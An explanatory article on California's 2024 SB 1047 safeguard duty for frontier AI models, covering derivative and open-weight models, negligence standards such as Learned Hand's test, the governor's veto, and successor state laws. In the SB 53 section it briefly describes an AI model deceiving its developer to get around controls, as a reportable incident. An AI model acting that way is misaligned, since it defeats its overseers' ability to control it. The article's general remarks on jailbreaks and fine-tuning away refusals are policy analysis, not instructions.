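# Reasonable safeguards against misuse of hazardous AI capabilities and against harmful derivative models

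## What did California's 2024 bill ask of a developer before release?

A duty of reasonable safeguards requires the developer of a powerful artificial intelligence model to take precautions before release to prevent people from using it to cause harm on a very large scale. California came close to enacting such a duty in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in February, both houses of the legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Which safeguards count as reasonable is still an open question in both law and engineering.

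The duty covered both the developer's own model and "derivative models", the copies and altered versions that other people make from it, often on computers the developer has no access to. How much a developer can do about derivative models depends largely on whether it has published the original model's weights.

### Weights, copies and altered copies

Weights are the numbers that determine what a model outputs, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve those outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own servers or a cloud partner's and letting people send requests to it. Others post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

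The difference is like that between a restaurant serving its dishes and publishing its recipes. Diners taste the dishes without seeing the recipes, and the restaurant can refuse an order or drop a dish from the menu. It loses that control if it prints the recipes in the newspaper, because people can cook what they like at home and cross out the warnings, and nobody can take back the printed copies. Adjusting a printed recipe is like fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Both the adjusted recipe and an exact photocopy correspond to derivative models.

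Fine-tuning a model takes far less data than the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the hearing of 18 June, compared two figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), according to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. If both figures are about right, the original training used some 65 million times as much data as is needed to start changing the model's behaviour.

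The same analysis gave arguments for and against publishing models openly. Independent experts can examine an open model and hold it to account, which they cannot do with a closed one. But people can also easily alter an open model, and some will do so for harmful purposes.

### Which models the April text covered

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The fourth, dated 16 April 2024, contained the strictest form of the safeguard duty and an exemption that later drafts dropped.

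In that version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that. A model was also covered if its developer had used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This second test allowed for better training methods. If engineers learned to get the same performance from a fifth of the computing power, a model trained that way would still have been covered.

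Size alone did not make a model dangerous in the bill's terms. The central concept was the "hazardous capability", an ability that people could use to bring about one of a short list of harms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
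- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill called these "critical harms". An ability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The baseline was a person with no access to any covered model, so a developer could not excuse its release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous covered model already on the market. Later arguments about open weights usually used a different measure, marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

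The definition also covered abilities that the unmodified model did not show. A model counted as having a dangerous ability if outside experts who set out to demonstrate it could bring it out by fine-tuning or otherwise modifying the model.

### The limited duty exemption

A developer could avoid most of these obligations by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for changes people might make after training. Earlier drafts had required every developer of a covered model to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination"; the April amendments renamed this and made it optional.

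To earn the exemption, a developer had to allow for later changes to its model. The bill's list of "posttraining modifications" included additional training, giving the model tools, combining it with other software, and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". A developer therefore could not earn the exemption by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, because it had to consider what the model could do with those refusals removed.

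A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. Before training, with no model to test yet, it could argue that the planned model would score lower than a reference model on all relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference model had to either already have an exemption or fall below the threshold and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. After training, a developer without an exemption had to test the model's capabilities and could claim one based on the results. In both cases, the developer certified its reasons under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office.

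A developer that had honestly but wrongly claimed an exemption before training stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties. An exemption was unreasonable, and gave no protection, if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a weakness in its tests. Developers therefore had to keep up with their competitors' findings, because a problem counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal standards agency), the Frontier Model Division, or a testing body that either agency cited.

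### What section 22603(d) required before release

For a developer without the exemption, duties began before training. The developer had to protect the weights from theft, including by well-resourced attackers, build the capability to shut the model down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would neither produce a model with a hazardous capability nor enable a derivative with one, or else that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms from such a capability. The bill therefore allowed a developer to build and release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough.

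Section 22603(d) set out what the developer of the original model had to have in place before "commercial, public, or widespread use".

The developer first had to put "reasonable safeguards and requirements" in place. These had to "prevent" anyone from "being able to" cause a critical harm with the model's hazardous capabilities or those of a derivative. "Being able to" is strong language, because terms of service that forbid weapons work don't remove a user's ability to do it. On a natural reading, such terms would not have been enough alone. The strength of the whole clause depends on how much "reasonable" softens "prevent", which is a question about negligence law as much as about this bill.

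The safeguards also had to prevent an individual from using the model to create a derivative that went on to cause a critical harm. This duty overlapped with the one about misuse, but it did not mention the original model's hazardous capabilities. Suppose a developer releases a model with little knowledge of virology, and a stranger fine-tunes it on specialist papers until it is dangerous. The clause covered this case even though much of the danger comes from the stranger's training data. The host of a model can decide whether to offer fine-tuning and can inspect the data that customers submit for it, but a developer that has published its weights has neither option.

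The developer also had to ensure, "to the extent reasonably possible", that investigators could reliably attribute the model's actions, and any critical harm that followed, to the model and to the user responsible. The two clauses about prevention had no similar qualifier. Traceability, too, depends heavily on how the model is released. A hosting company can keep account records and logs of requests, while a model running on a private computer sends nothing back to its maker.

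Paragraph (2) required the original developer to provide people building on its model with "reasonable requirements" meant to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with what they built. The bill did not specify the form of these requirements, though licence terms would have been the obvious choice. It relied on the original developer to impose them because its definition of "developer" excluded end users and application developers who use other companies' models, and it placed few duties on either group directly.

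Paragraph (3) required a developer to "refrain" from release if there remained an unreasonable risk that an individual could use the hazardous capabilities of the model, or of a derivative based on it, to cause a critical harm. This applied even if the developer had installed every safeguard known to the industry. A last paragraph required any other measures that were reasonably necessary in light of official guidance.

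The attorney general could sue over violations. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order the developer to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### Safeguards that users "cannot remove or bypass"

The sentence most directly relevant to open weights was in subdivision (e), separate from the list of release duties. It required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards periodically, to account for models' growing capabilities and as reasonably necessary to ensure that the model or its users "cannot remove or bypass" them.

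Safeguards can be bypassed or removed. A jailbreak bypasses them by prompting the model in a way that gets past them without changing its weights, and both hosted and open-weight models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Removal is mainly a problem for open-weight models. Many of a hosted model's protections are outside the weights, such as filters on requests and answers, checks on accounts, and staff who look into suspicious use. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the protections the developer trained into the model, such as a habit of refusing certain requests, and can try to train them out.

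Re-evaluation is also less useful once the weights are public. A company can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, but after publishing the weights it can only release a corrected version. The old copies keep working, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to update.

Read literally, subdivision (e) set a goal that an open-weight model could meet only if its safeguards survived deliberate changes to the weights, which engineers call tamper resistance. That reading may be too harsh, because the provision imposed a duty to re-evaluate, qualified by "reasonably necessary", and did not flatly require safeguards that nobody could remove. Still, section 22603 made no exception for open models, and the bill offered no separate path for a developer that wanted to publish the weights of a covered model with a hazardous capability. The bill did define "open-source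 artificial intelligence model" and set up an advisory committee on the subject, whose tasks included evaluation guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities and possible tax credits for open models below the threshold.

### How the duty changed between April and August

The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly then changed it considerably, including its safeguard duty.

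| Version | Covered models under the duty | Safeguards before release | Bar on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Those without a limited duty exemption | "Reasonable safeguards and requirements" to prevent individuals from being able to cause critical harm with the model or a derivative, or to make a derivative that caused it | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains |
| June, with the Assembly committee's amendments | All; exemption removed | "Reasonable safeguards" to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm | Prohibition, if there is an unreasonable risk that they "can cause or enable" critical harm |
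| Late August, as passed | All | "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" to prevent them from causing or materially enabling critical harm | Prohibition, if there is an unreasonable risk that they "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |

The committee gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. One came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and called the exemption a "catch-22", arguing that a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified but could not train the model until it knew. This misread the bill. Developers did not have to claim the exemption before training, and they did not need a finished model to make the comparison with an existing one. A developer could also train its model without the exemption, then test it and claim the exemption afterwards. Until then, the developer had to meet the pre-training duties,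 which were a real burden but far less than a ban on training.

The committee's other reason was that the bill assumed models above a certain size are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued instead that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. The essay treated the computing threshold as one of two ways to target the bill at models that could do massive harm. Without the exemption, the bill had to rely almost entirely on the threshold to target those models.

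In June, the committee also replaced the word "refrain" with a prohibition, after consulting a dictionary and concluding that "refrain" arguably required developers only to try their best not to release a dangerous model. It closed a loophole that could have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was exempt, because unmodified copies counted as derivatives and derivatives were free of most duties. The amended bill dropped the term "hazardous capability" and relied instead on the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also dropped the comparison with a world without covered models, and instead excluded harms from information that was publicly accessible anyway.

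The August amendments mostly loosened the bill's requirements. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. They added "materially" to "enabled" so that a developer would not be responsible for harm that a malicious person could have caused just as easily without its model. The overview also announced a permanent $10 million floor, under which anyone who spent less than that on computing to fine-tune a covered model would have no obligations.

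The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August, with 48 votes in favour according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate agreed to it the next day. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final version sent to the governor, differs from the April version in several ways that the table leaves out. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing, and the bill dropped the alternative test based on performance. It also dropped the duty to set requirements for those who build on the model and the separate duty to prevent harmful derivatives, although the general safeguard duty still covered derivatives. Developers had to take reasonable care that harms could be traced to the model or its derivatives, but the text no longer mentioned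 the user responsible.

Only an annual re-evaluation remained of subdivision (e), now in subdivision (d), and the words "cannot remove or bypass" were gone. For publishers of open weights, that was the most welcome deletion in the bill, but the definition of post-training modification still included the removal of safeguards, and the developer's written protocol still had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of such modifications. If a developer knew that a few hours of fine-tuning would remove its model's safeguards, it would have had to include that in the assessment and then decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable.

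### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, set out in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He argued that any such framework should be based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing, and should be able to keep pace with them.

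The objection about scope applied more strongly to the final bill than it would have to the April version. The April version could cover a model because of its performance, and it exempted a model from most requirements if the developer showed that it was not dangerous. By August both provisions were gone, leaving nearly the same test of cost and computing power that Newsom criticised. But even the April version would have missed a small model built for a single dangerous purpose.

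In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and said a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He did not discuss the wording of the safeguard duty or mention open weights in the message. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill on the subject.

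## When does a safeguard count as reasonable?

The word "reasonable" in SB 1047 comes from negligence law, which decides when people must pay for harm they caused by carelessness. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. Good intentions are no defence if a careful person would have done more, but someone who took proper care and still caused an accident owes nothing. Courts also expect people with special skills to use them, so they would compare an AI developer with a competent AI developer rather than an ordinary person.

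### Learned Hand's test

The best-known answer to how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a flour barge was partly to blame for its sinking. In January 1944 the barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

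Hand reviewed earlier decisions about absent bargees, the oldest from 1843, and found no general rule. He thought none was possible, because the care an owner owes depends on three things that vary: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, so the owner must take more care. The burden includes more than money. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", since a man has to go ashore sometimes. He held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during working daylight hours unless there was a good excuse.

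His division of the losses also matters for AI safeguards, because he held the owner responsible only for harm that the missing precaution would have prevented. A bargee on board would not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, so her owner could recover all the collision damage from the other companies. But a bargee would have got help before the barge sank, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a sympathetic guide to the August text, described a similar limit, in which judges would often ask whether a malicious person could have caused the harm anyway, without the developer's model.

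### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Because half the risk remains, the safeguard's cost can fairly be compared with only the part of the expected loss that it removes.

If the disaster would cause $500 million of damage, the safeguard saves 0.0005 × $500 million, or $250,000 a year. That is far less than it costs, so a developer could leave it out without being negligent. If the damage would be $1 trillion, the same safeguard saves $500 million a year, a hundred times its cost, and leaving it out would be very hard to defend. The safeguard breaks even at $10 billion of damage.

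Both harms would have counted as critical harms under SB 1047, the larger one because it involves a weapon that causes mass casualties. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at about $13 million in 2023. At that value, 75,000 deaths amount to a loss of roughly a trillion dollars.

The table also varies the starting risk. Each cell gives the expected yearly saving from halving that risk, which can be compared with the $5 million cost.

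| Yearly risk without the safeguard | Harm of $500 million | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $250,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $250 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The safeguard clearly passes in one cell, breaks even in two and fails in the other six. So the answer depends on the probability and size of the harm, and nobody can measure either well. Ten years without a disaster would be about 99 percent likely if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 and almost certain if it were 1 in a million, so we can't use a clean record to tell the two apart. Yet for a trillion-dollar harm, the safeguard is worth a thousand times as much at the higher risk. The assumption that the safeguard halves the risk would also be a guess.

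Even for a case about barges, Justia's commentary calls the formula "somewhat misleading", because people can evaluate each variable in many ways. The formula is more useful as a guide to what the parties should argue about. A developer that never tried to estimate the danger would struggle to explain why it thought a cheap precaution was unnecessary.

Hand's test is harder to apply when the precaution is to withhold the model altogether, as the April bill required if an unreasonable risk remained. The burden is then everything people would lose without the model, including its use in research and defence, and estimates of that loss differ at least as widely as estimates of the risk.

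### What other companies do

Since estimates are so uncertain, a developer might prefer to argue that it did what its competitors do. Courts give that argument some weight but don't treat it as decisive. The leading authority is an earlier opinion by Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*.

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia when an easterly gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather broadcasts had predicted strengthening winds, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs did not receive the evening forecast because their only radio sets, which belonged to the masters, did not work. The tugs' owner could fairly argue that radios were not yet standard, because only one line supplied its tugs with them.

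Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but said that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new device and that courts ultimately decide what care requires. The case was easy because a radio cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and warned of dangers that a tug could learn of in no other way. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and Hand concluded that they were right and the others were "too slack".

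One AI developer's safeguard can therefore raise the standard for the rest, provided it is affordable and works. A court would not necessarily require a safeguard that nobody has managed to build. Custom can still matter, though. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether a barge needed anyone aboard at night, and thought this might be a question "where custom should control".

### Answering for a stranger's crime

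SB 1047 was largely about harm that somebody else chooses to do, unlike the harm done by a barge that breaks loose. Courts hesitate to make one person pay for another's crime, and they often treat a deliberate criminal act as breaking the link between the original carelessness and the harm. They make an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a hotel that hands a room key to anyone who asks can still be blamed when a thief uses one. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, includes this exception.

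Much then depends on what the defendant could foresee. In one case that Hand reviewed, boys maliciously cast a power boat loose from its moorings, and the court did not blame the owner for having no watchman. In another, dockworkers cast off some of a barge's lines while the bargee was at breakfast. The court held that owner liable because the bargee must have known they were likely to do it.

California's courts also weigh foreseeability against the burden of the precaution. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the state's supreme court held that a shopping centre with no notice of similar violent crimes on its premises had no duty to hire security guards. Courts require an expensive precaution only when the crime is highly foreseeable, though they may require a cheap one when there is less warning. This approach fits AI catastrophes badly, because no similar incident would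 precede the first one.

Before asking whether a safeguard was reasonable, a court must decide whether the defendant owed the victim any duty to control a third person. Courts usually look for a special relationship, as in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where the California Supreme Court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient threatened. It is uncertain whether an AI company has such a relationship with its users, and a relationship with a stranger who downloaded its weights is even harder to establish.

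In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, argued that AI developers should have to investigate catastrophic uses of their systems and take reasonable measures against them. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, the company wrote, courts would rightly not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent such use. But AI developers can in principle train their systems to refuse destructive tasks. The argument depends on the developer's ability to prevent misuse, which is much weaker if users can train the refusals out of their own copy of a model.

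### What the April bill told developers and courts to look at

The April bill made "reasonable" more specific than ordinary negligence law would have. The California Legislature's text of 16 April required a developer without the limited duty exemption to "implement all covered guidance" before training. Covered guidance meant relevant guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the new Frontier Model Division, together with industry best practices, including precautions taken by developers of comparable models. Falling behind the industry could therefore have been a violation in itself, whereas under Hand's rule in *The T.J. Hooper* it is evidence of carelessness. By August the bill only required developers to consider official guidance and reputable standards.

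The division also had to draft model jury instructions for cases about breaches of the safeguard duties. In drafting them, it had to consider:

- how rigorous and detailed the protocol was that the developer faithfully carried out
- whether that protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of comparable developers
- the extent and quality of its safeguards and tests for the capability in question
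- whether the developer followed its own protocol, and whether doing so fully might have avoided the harm
- how carefully it investigated, documented and measured the risks, given the state of the art

None of this would have bound a court directly, because the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, could decline to adopt the instructions. The August amendments moved the idea into the bill's duty of care. Calvin explained that the quality of a developer's protocol and its investigation of risks now helped determine whether it had taken reasonable care.

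The factors mostly concern a developer's process, which a jury can assess from documents without deciding how likely a catastrophe was. They could still count against a company that wrote an ambitious protocol and then ignored it, because the protocol itself would be evidence. That gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep protocols modest. Comparison with other developers offers some protection against this, but only if at least one of them sets a demanding standard.

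The bill's foreseeability rule applied only to claims for the exemption. It treated a risk as foreseeable if another developer or a recognised testing body had already identified it, even if the risk had not yet caused a disaster. The other developer did not need to have published its finding, so a company could in theory have lost its exemption over a risk that a rival had found and kept secret. The division was supposed to set up confidential forums where developers could share their methods of managing risk, which might have helped.

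### "Prevent", "reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

The bill used three wordings over time to set the level of the duty. In April, it required safeguards to "prevent" critical harm and the developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" against it. In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance".

Suppose a developer runs every known test for dangerous biological abilities, pays good outside experts to test the model too, and gets results too ambiguous to support any conclusion. Taken alone, "prevent" is the strictest of the three standards, since the developer's diligence is irrelevant if someone was able to cause the harm. The April text softened it by asking for "reasonable safeguards". "Reasonable assurance" requires evidence good enough to justify confidence in the result. Financial auditors use the phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, which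 ambiguous tests don't provide. "Reasonable care" is about conduct, so this developer might well have satisfied it, but it still could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Calvin said the August change clarified the bill and aligned it with the usual standard in tort law. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, called reasonable care "an even lower standard". Lovely is right about the developer with the ambiguous tests, and such cases are likely to be common while the science of testing is new. But reasonable care can also be strict, because Hand's test requires more care as the possible harm grows, and a court that took the trillion-dollar column seriously could expect a great deal.

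### Was the standard too vague?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill "troublingly vague" in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, before the change to reasonable care. At that point, the bill's only definition of reasonable assurance was that it did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The firm complained that this gave developers no guidance on what would suffice short of certainty. It said courts might eventually settle the meaning, but the uncertainty would deter people from building models until then. It added that vague laws may be unconstitutional, particularly if they carry criminal penalties, and that company officers would have to certify uncertain judgements about risk under penalty of perjury.

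Some opponents went further and treated the standard as impossible to meet. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill required developers to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the listed harms. Lovely replied that this was false because the bill had only ever required reasonable assurance, and its text expressly ruled out requiring certainty. This rebuts the claim about proof but leaves open how much assurance would have been enough, which was the complaint in the firm's letter.

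The bill's supporters answered that its terms were already standard in law. The *Section-By-Section Summary* called both "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" extremely common legal standards, and pointed out that tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. Its definition of an unreasonable risk, "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", is circular and unlikely to have reassured anyone who found the bill vague. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a more practical answer, that the requirements were "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that the developers already claimed to follow.

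Both sides had a point. The words are old, and judges apply them every day to drivers and doctors. But drivers can predict what "reasonable" requires because courts have decided a huge number of driving cases, and in 2024 there was no comparable body of cases on hazardous AI capabilities. The August amendments partly met the objection. According to Calvin, they removed the penalty of perjury and allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

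The two sides also disagreed about whether the liability was new. Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that developers were already liable under existing law. The firm replied that contracts between developers and users generally bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That reply is weak for the harms that mattered most under the bill, because the victims of a weapon would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. The firm had a stronger argument that the attorney general's powers and penalties went beyond existing tort law. Wiener also overstated developers' existing liability, since courts hesitate to hold anyone liable for a stranger's crime.

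A group of startups objected that companies have little or no control over a model once somebody has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Calvin responded by pointing to the word "materially", added in August, which protects a developer whose model made no difference but offers much less protection to one whose model did. Whether such a developer could ever publish its weights is a separate question.

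### Anthropic's proposal to judge outcomes

Anthropic agreed that the state should not write detailed rules for such a young field, but wanted to keep a strong incentive to be careful. In its July letter, it proposed requiring companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model to publish a safety and security protocol, but letting them decide what it contained. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly check that companies had published a protocol, carried it out and been honest about it, and could otherwise act only against imminent catastrophic risks. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

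Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, which was then less than a year old, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Drawing on this experience, the company argued that a state agency that had never built such models might require measures that did not work. Anthropic also thought its plan should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

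That last phrase is the plan's weakness, because most of the risk would fall on other people. The earlier safeguard, which costs $5 million and halves a risk of 1 in 1,000, is worth $500 million a year to the public if the harm would be a trillion dollars. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If everything it has is worth $5 billion, the safeguard saves it only $2.5 million a year in expected losses, so a purely self-interested owner would not adopt it. Liability after the event works better for companies with more to lose, and for disasters small enough that they could pay for them.

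The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener's team liked most of Anthropic's suggestions, but that Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. The August amendments were a compromise that kept penalties for an imminent risk, so Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* slightly oversimplified when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic noted that the attorney general could also still seek court orders to enforce the whole bill before any harm occurred.

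Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One remaining worry was that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, under binding rules from a state agency. They would probably have had to decide what reasonable care meant well before any court did. The company thought detailed rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

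### How "reasonable security" acquired its meaning

Data-security law started from similarly general wording. In 2004 California required businesses holding certain personal information to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" appropriate to that information, but did not list any. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, meanwhile treated poor security as an unfair or deceptive business practice. It settled dozens of cases, and lawyers studied its published complaints to learn which failures, such as default passwords or unencrypted card numbers, were likely to lead to FTC action.

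The hotel group Wyndham raised the vagueness objection in court after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. It argued that the FTC had never given fair notice of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015. The court reasoned that the law called for weighing costs and benefits in a test much like Hand's, and that after the second attack Wyndham should have seen that its security might fail that test. A year later California's attorney general, Kamala Harris, published a report that named 20 security controls as a minimum and described failing to adopt all the applicable ones as a lack of reasonable security.

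In 2018, however, another federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order told the company to make its security reasonable without saying what it had to do or stop doing. In 2021 the FTC rewrote its security rule for financial institutions, which had been fairly general since 2002, and added specific requirements such as encryption and multi-factor authentication.

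So a vague standard can become usable, but this one took well over a decade and many failures. Data breaches happen constantly, and since 2003 California has required companies to tell the people affected. The standard for AI safeguards can't become clear in the same way if the failures are mass-casualty attacks. The lessons would have to come from near misses, and the April bill provided for collecting them. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including the theft of weights and critical failures of the controls that limit changes to a model, and the Frontier Model Division would have published the reports without names.

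## Which laws and standards ask for such safeguards now?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing a model. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The European Union goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models sold there to reduce the risks as well as describe them. The other texts are official advice, voluntary promises and bills that Congress has not passed.

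### California requires a published plan

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, applies mitigations, and reviews whether they are adequate when deciding whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

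The company must follow its own framework and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum standard for the mitigations, so a company that honestly describes weak safeguards and applies them has complied. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 neither exempts open-weight models nor makes special rules for them. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, but this protection no longer matters once the company publishes the weights. The law has no equivalent of the 2024 clause about derivative models that later cause critical harm.

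Incident reporting survived from SB 1047 in a weaker form. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced a new channel for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and developers generally have 15 days to do so. The definition of such an incident excludes most near misses. Theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or injury, whereas the theft itself was reportable under the April 2024 bill. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but the state will still receive reports of far fewer failures than it would have under SB 1047.

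### New York signed a safeguard duty and then replaced it

New York came closer to the 2024 duty in SB 1047 than California has since. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required a large developer to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a frontier model, and prohibited deployment if the model would create such a risk. This was very close to the final text of SB 1047 but arguably stricter, because SB 1047 required developers only to take reasonable care to implement safeguards. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

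Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with a version of California's law. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a text based on SB 53 that kept a few stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would pass the agreed changes as "chapter amendments", which New York uses to revise a bill the governor has just signed.

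The amendments removed the safeguard duty and the ban on deployment. They cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a test based on computing costs with California's $500 million revenue threshold. The remaining duty is to publish a framework and follow it, from 1 January 2027.

New York's version is still somewhat harder to satisfy with vague language, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the risks, while California's law requires it to describe its "approach". Detail matters because the law is enforced mainly by comparing a company's conduct with its own words, and a vague promise is hard to break. Developers must also report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them.

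### Illinois adds compulsory auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It is the third state law built on what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called "the same core regulatory template". Unlike the first two, it requires large developers to pay independent auditors to inspect them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits become compulsory a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

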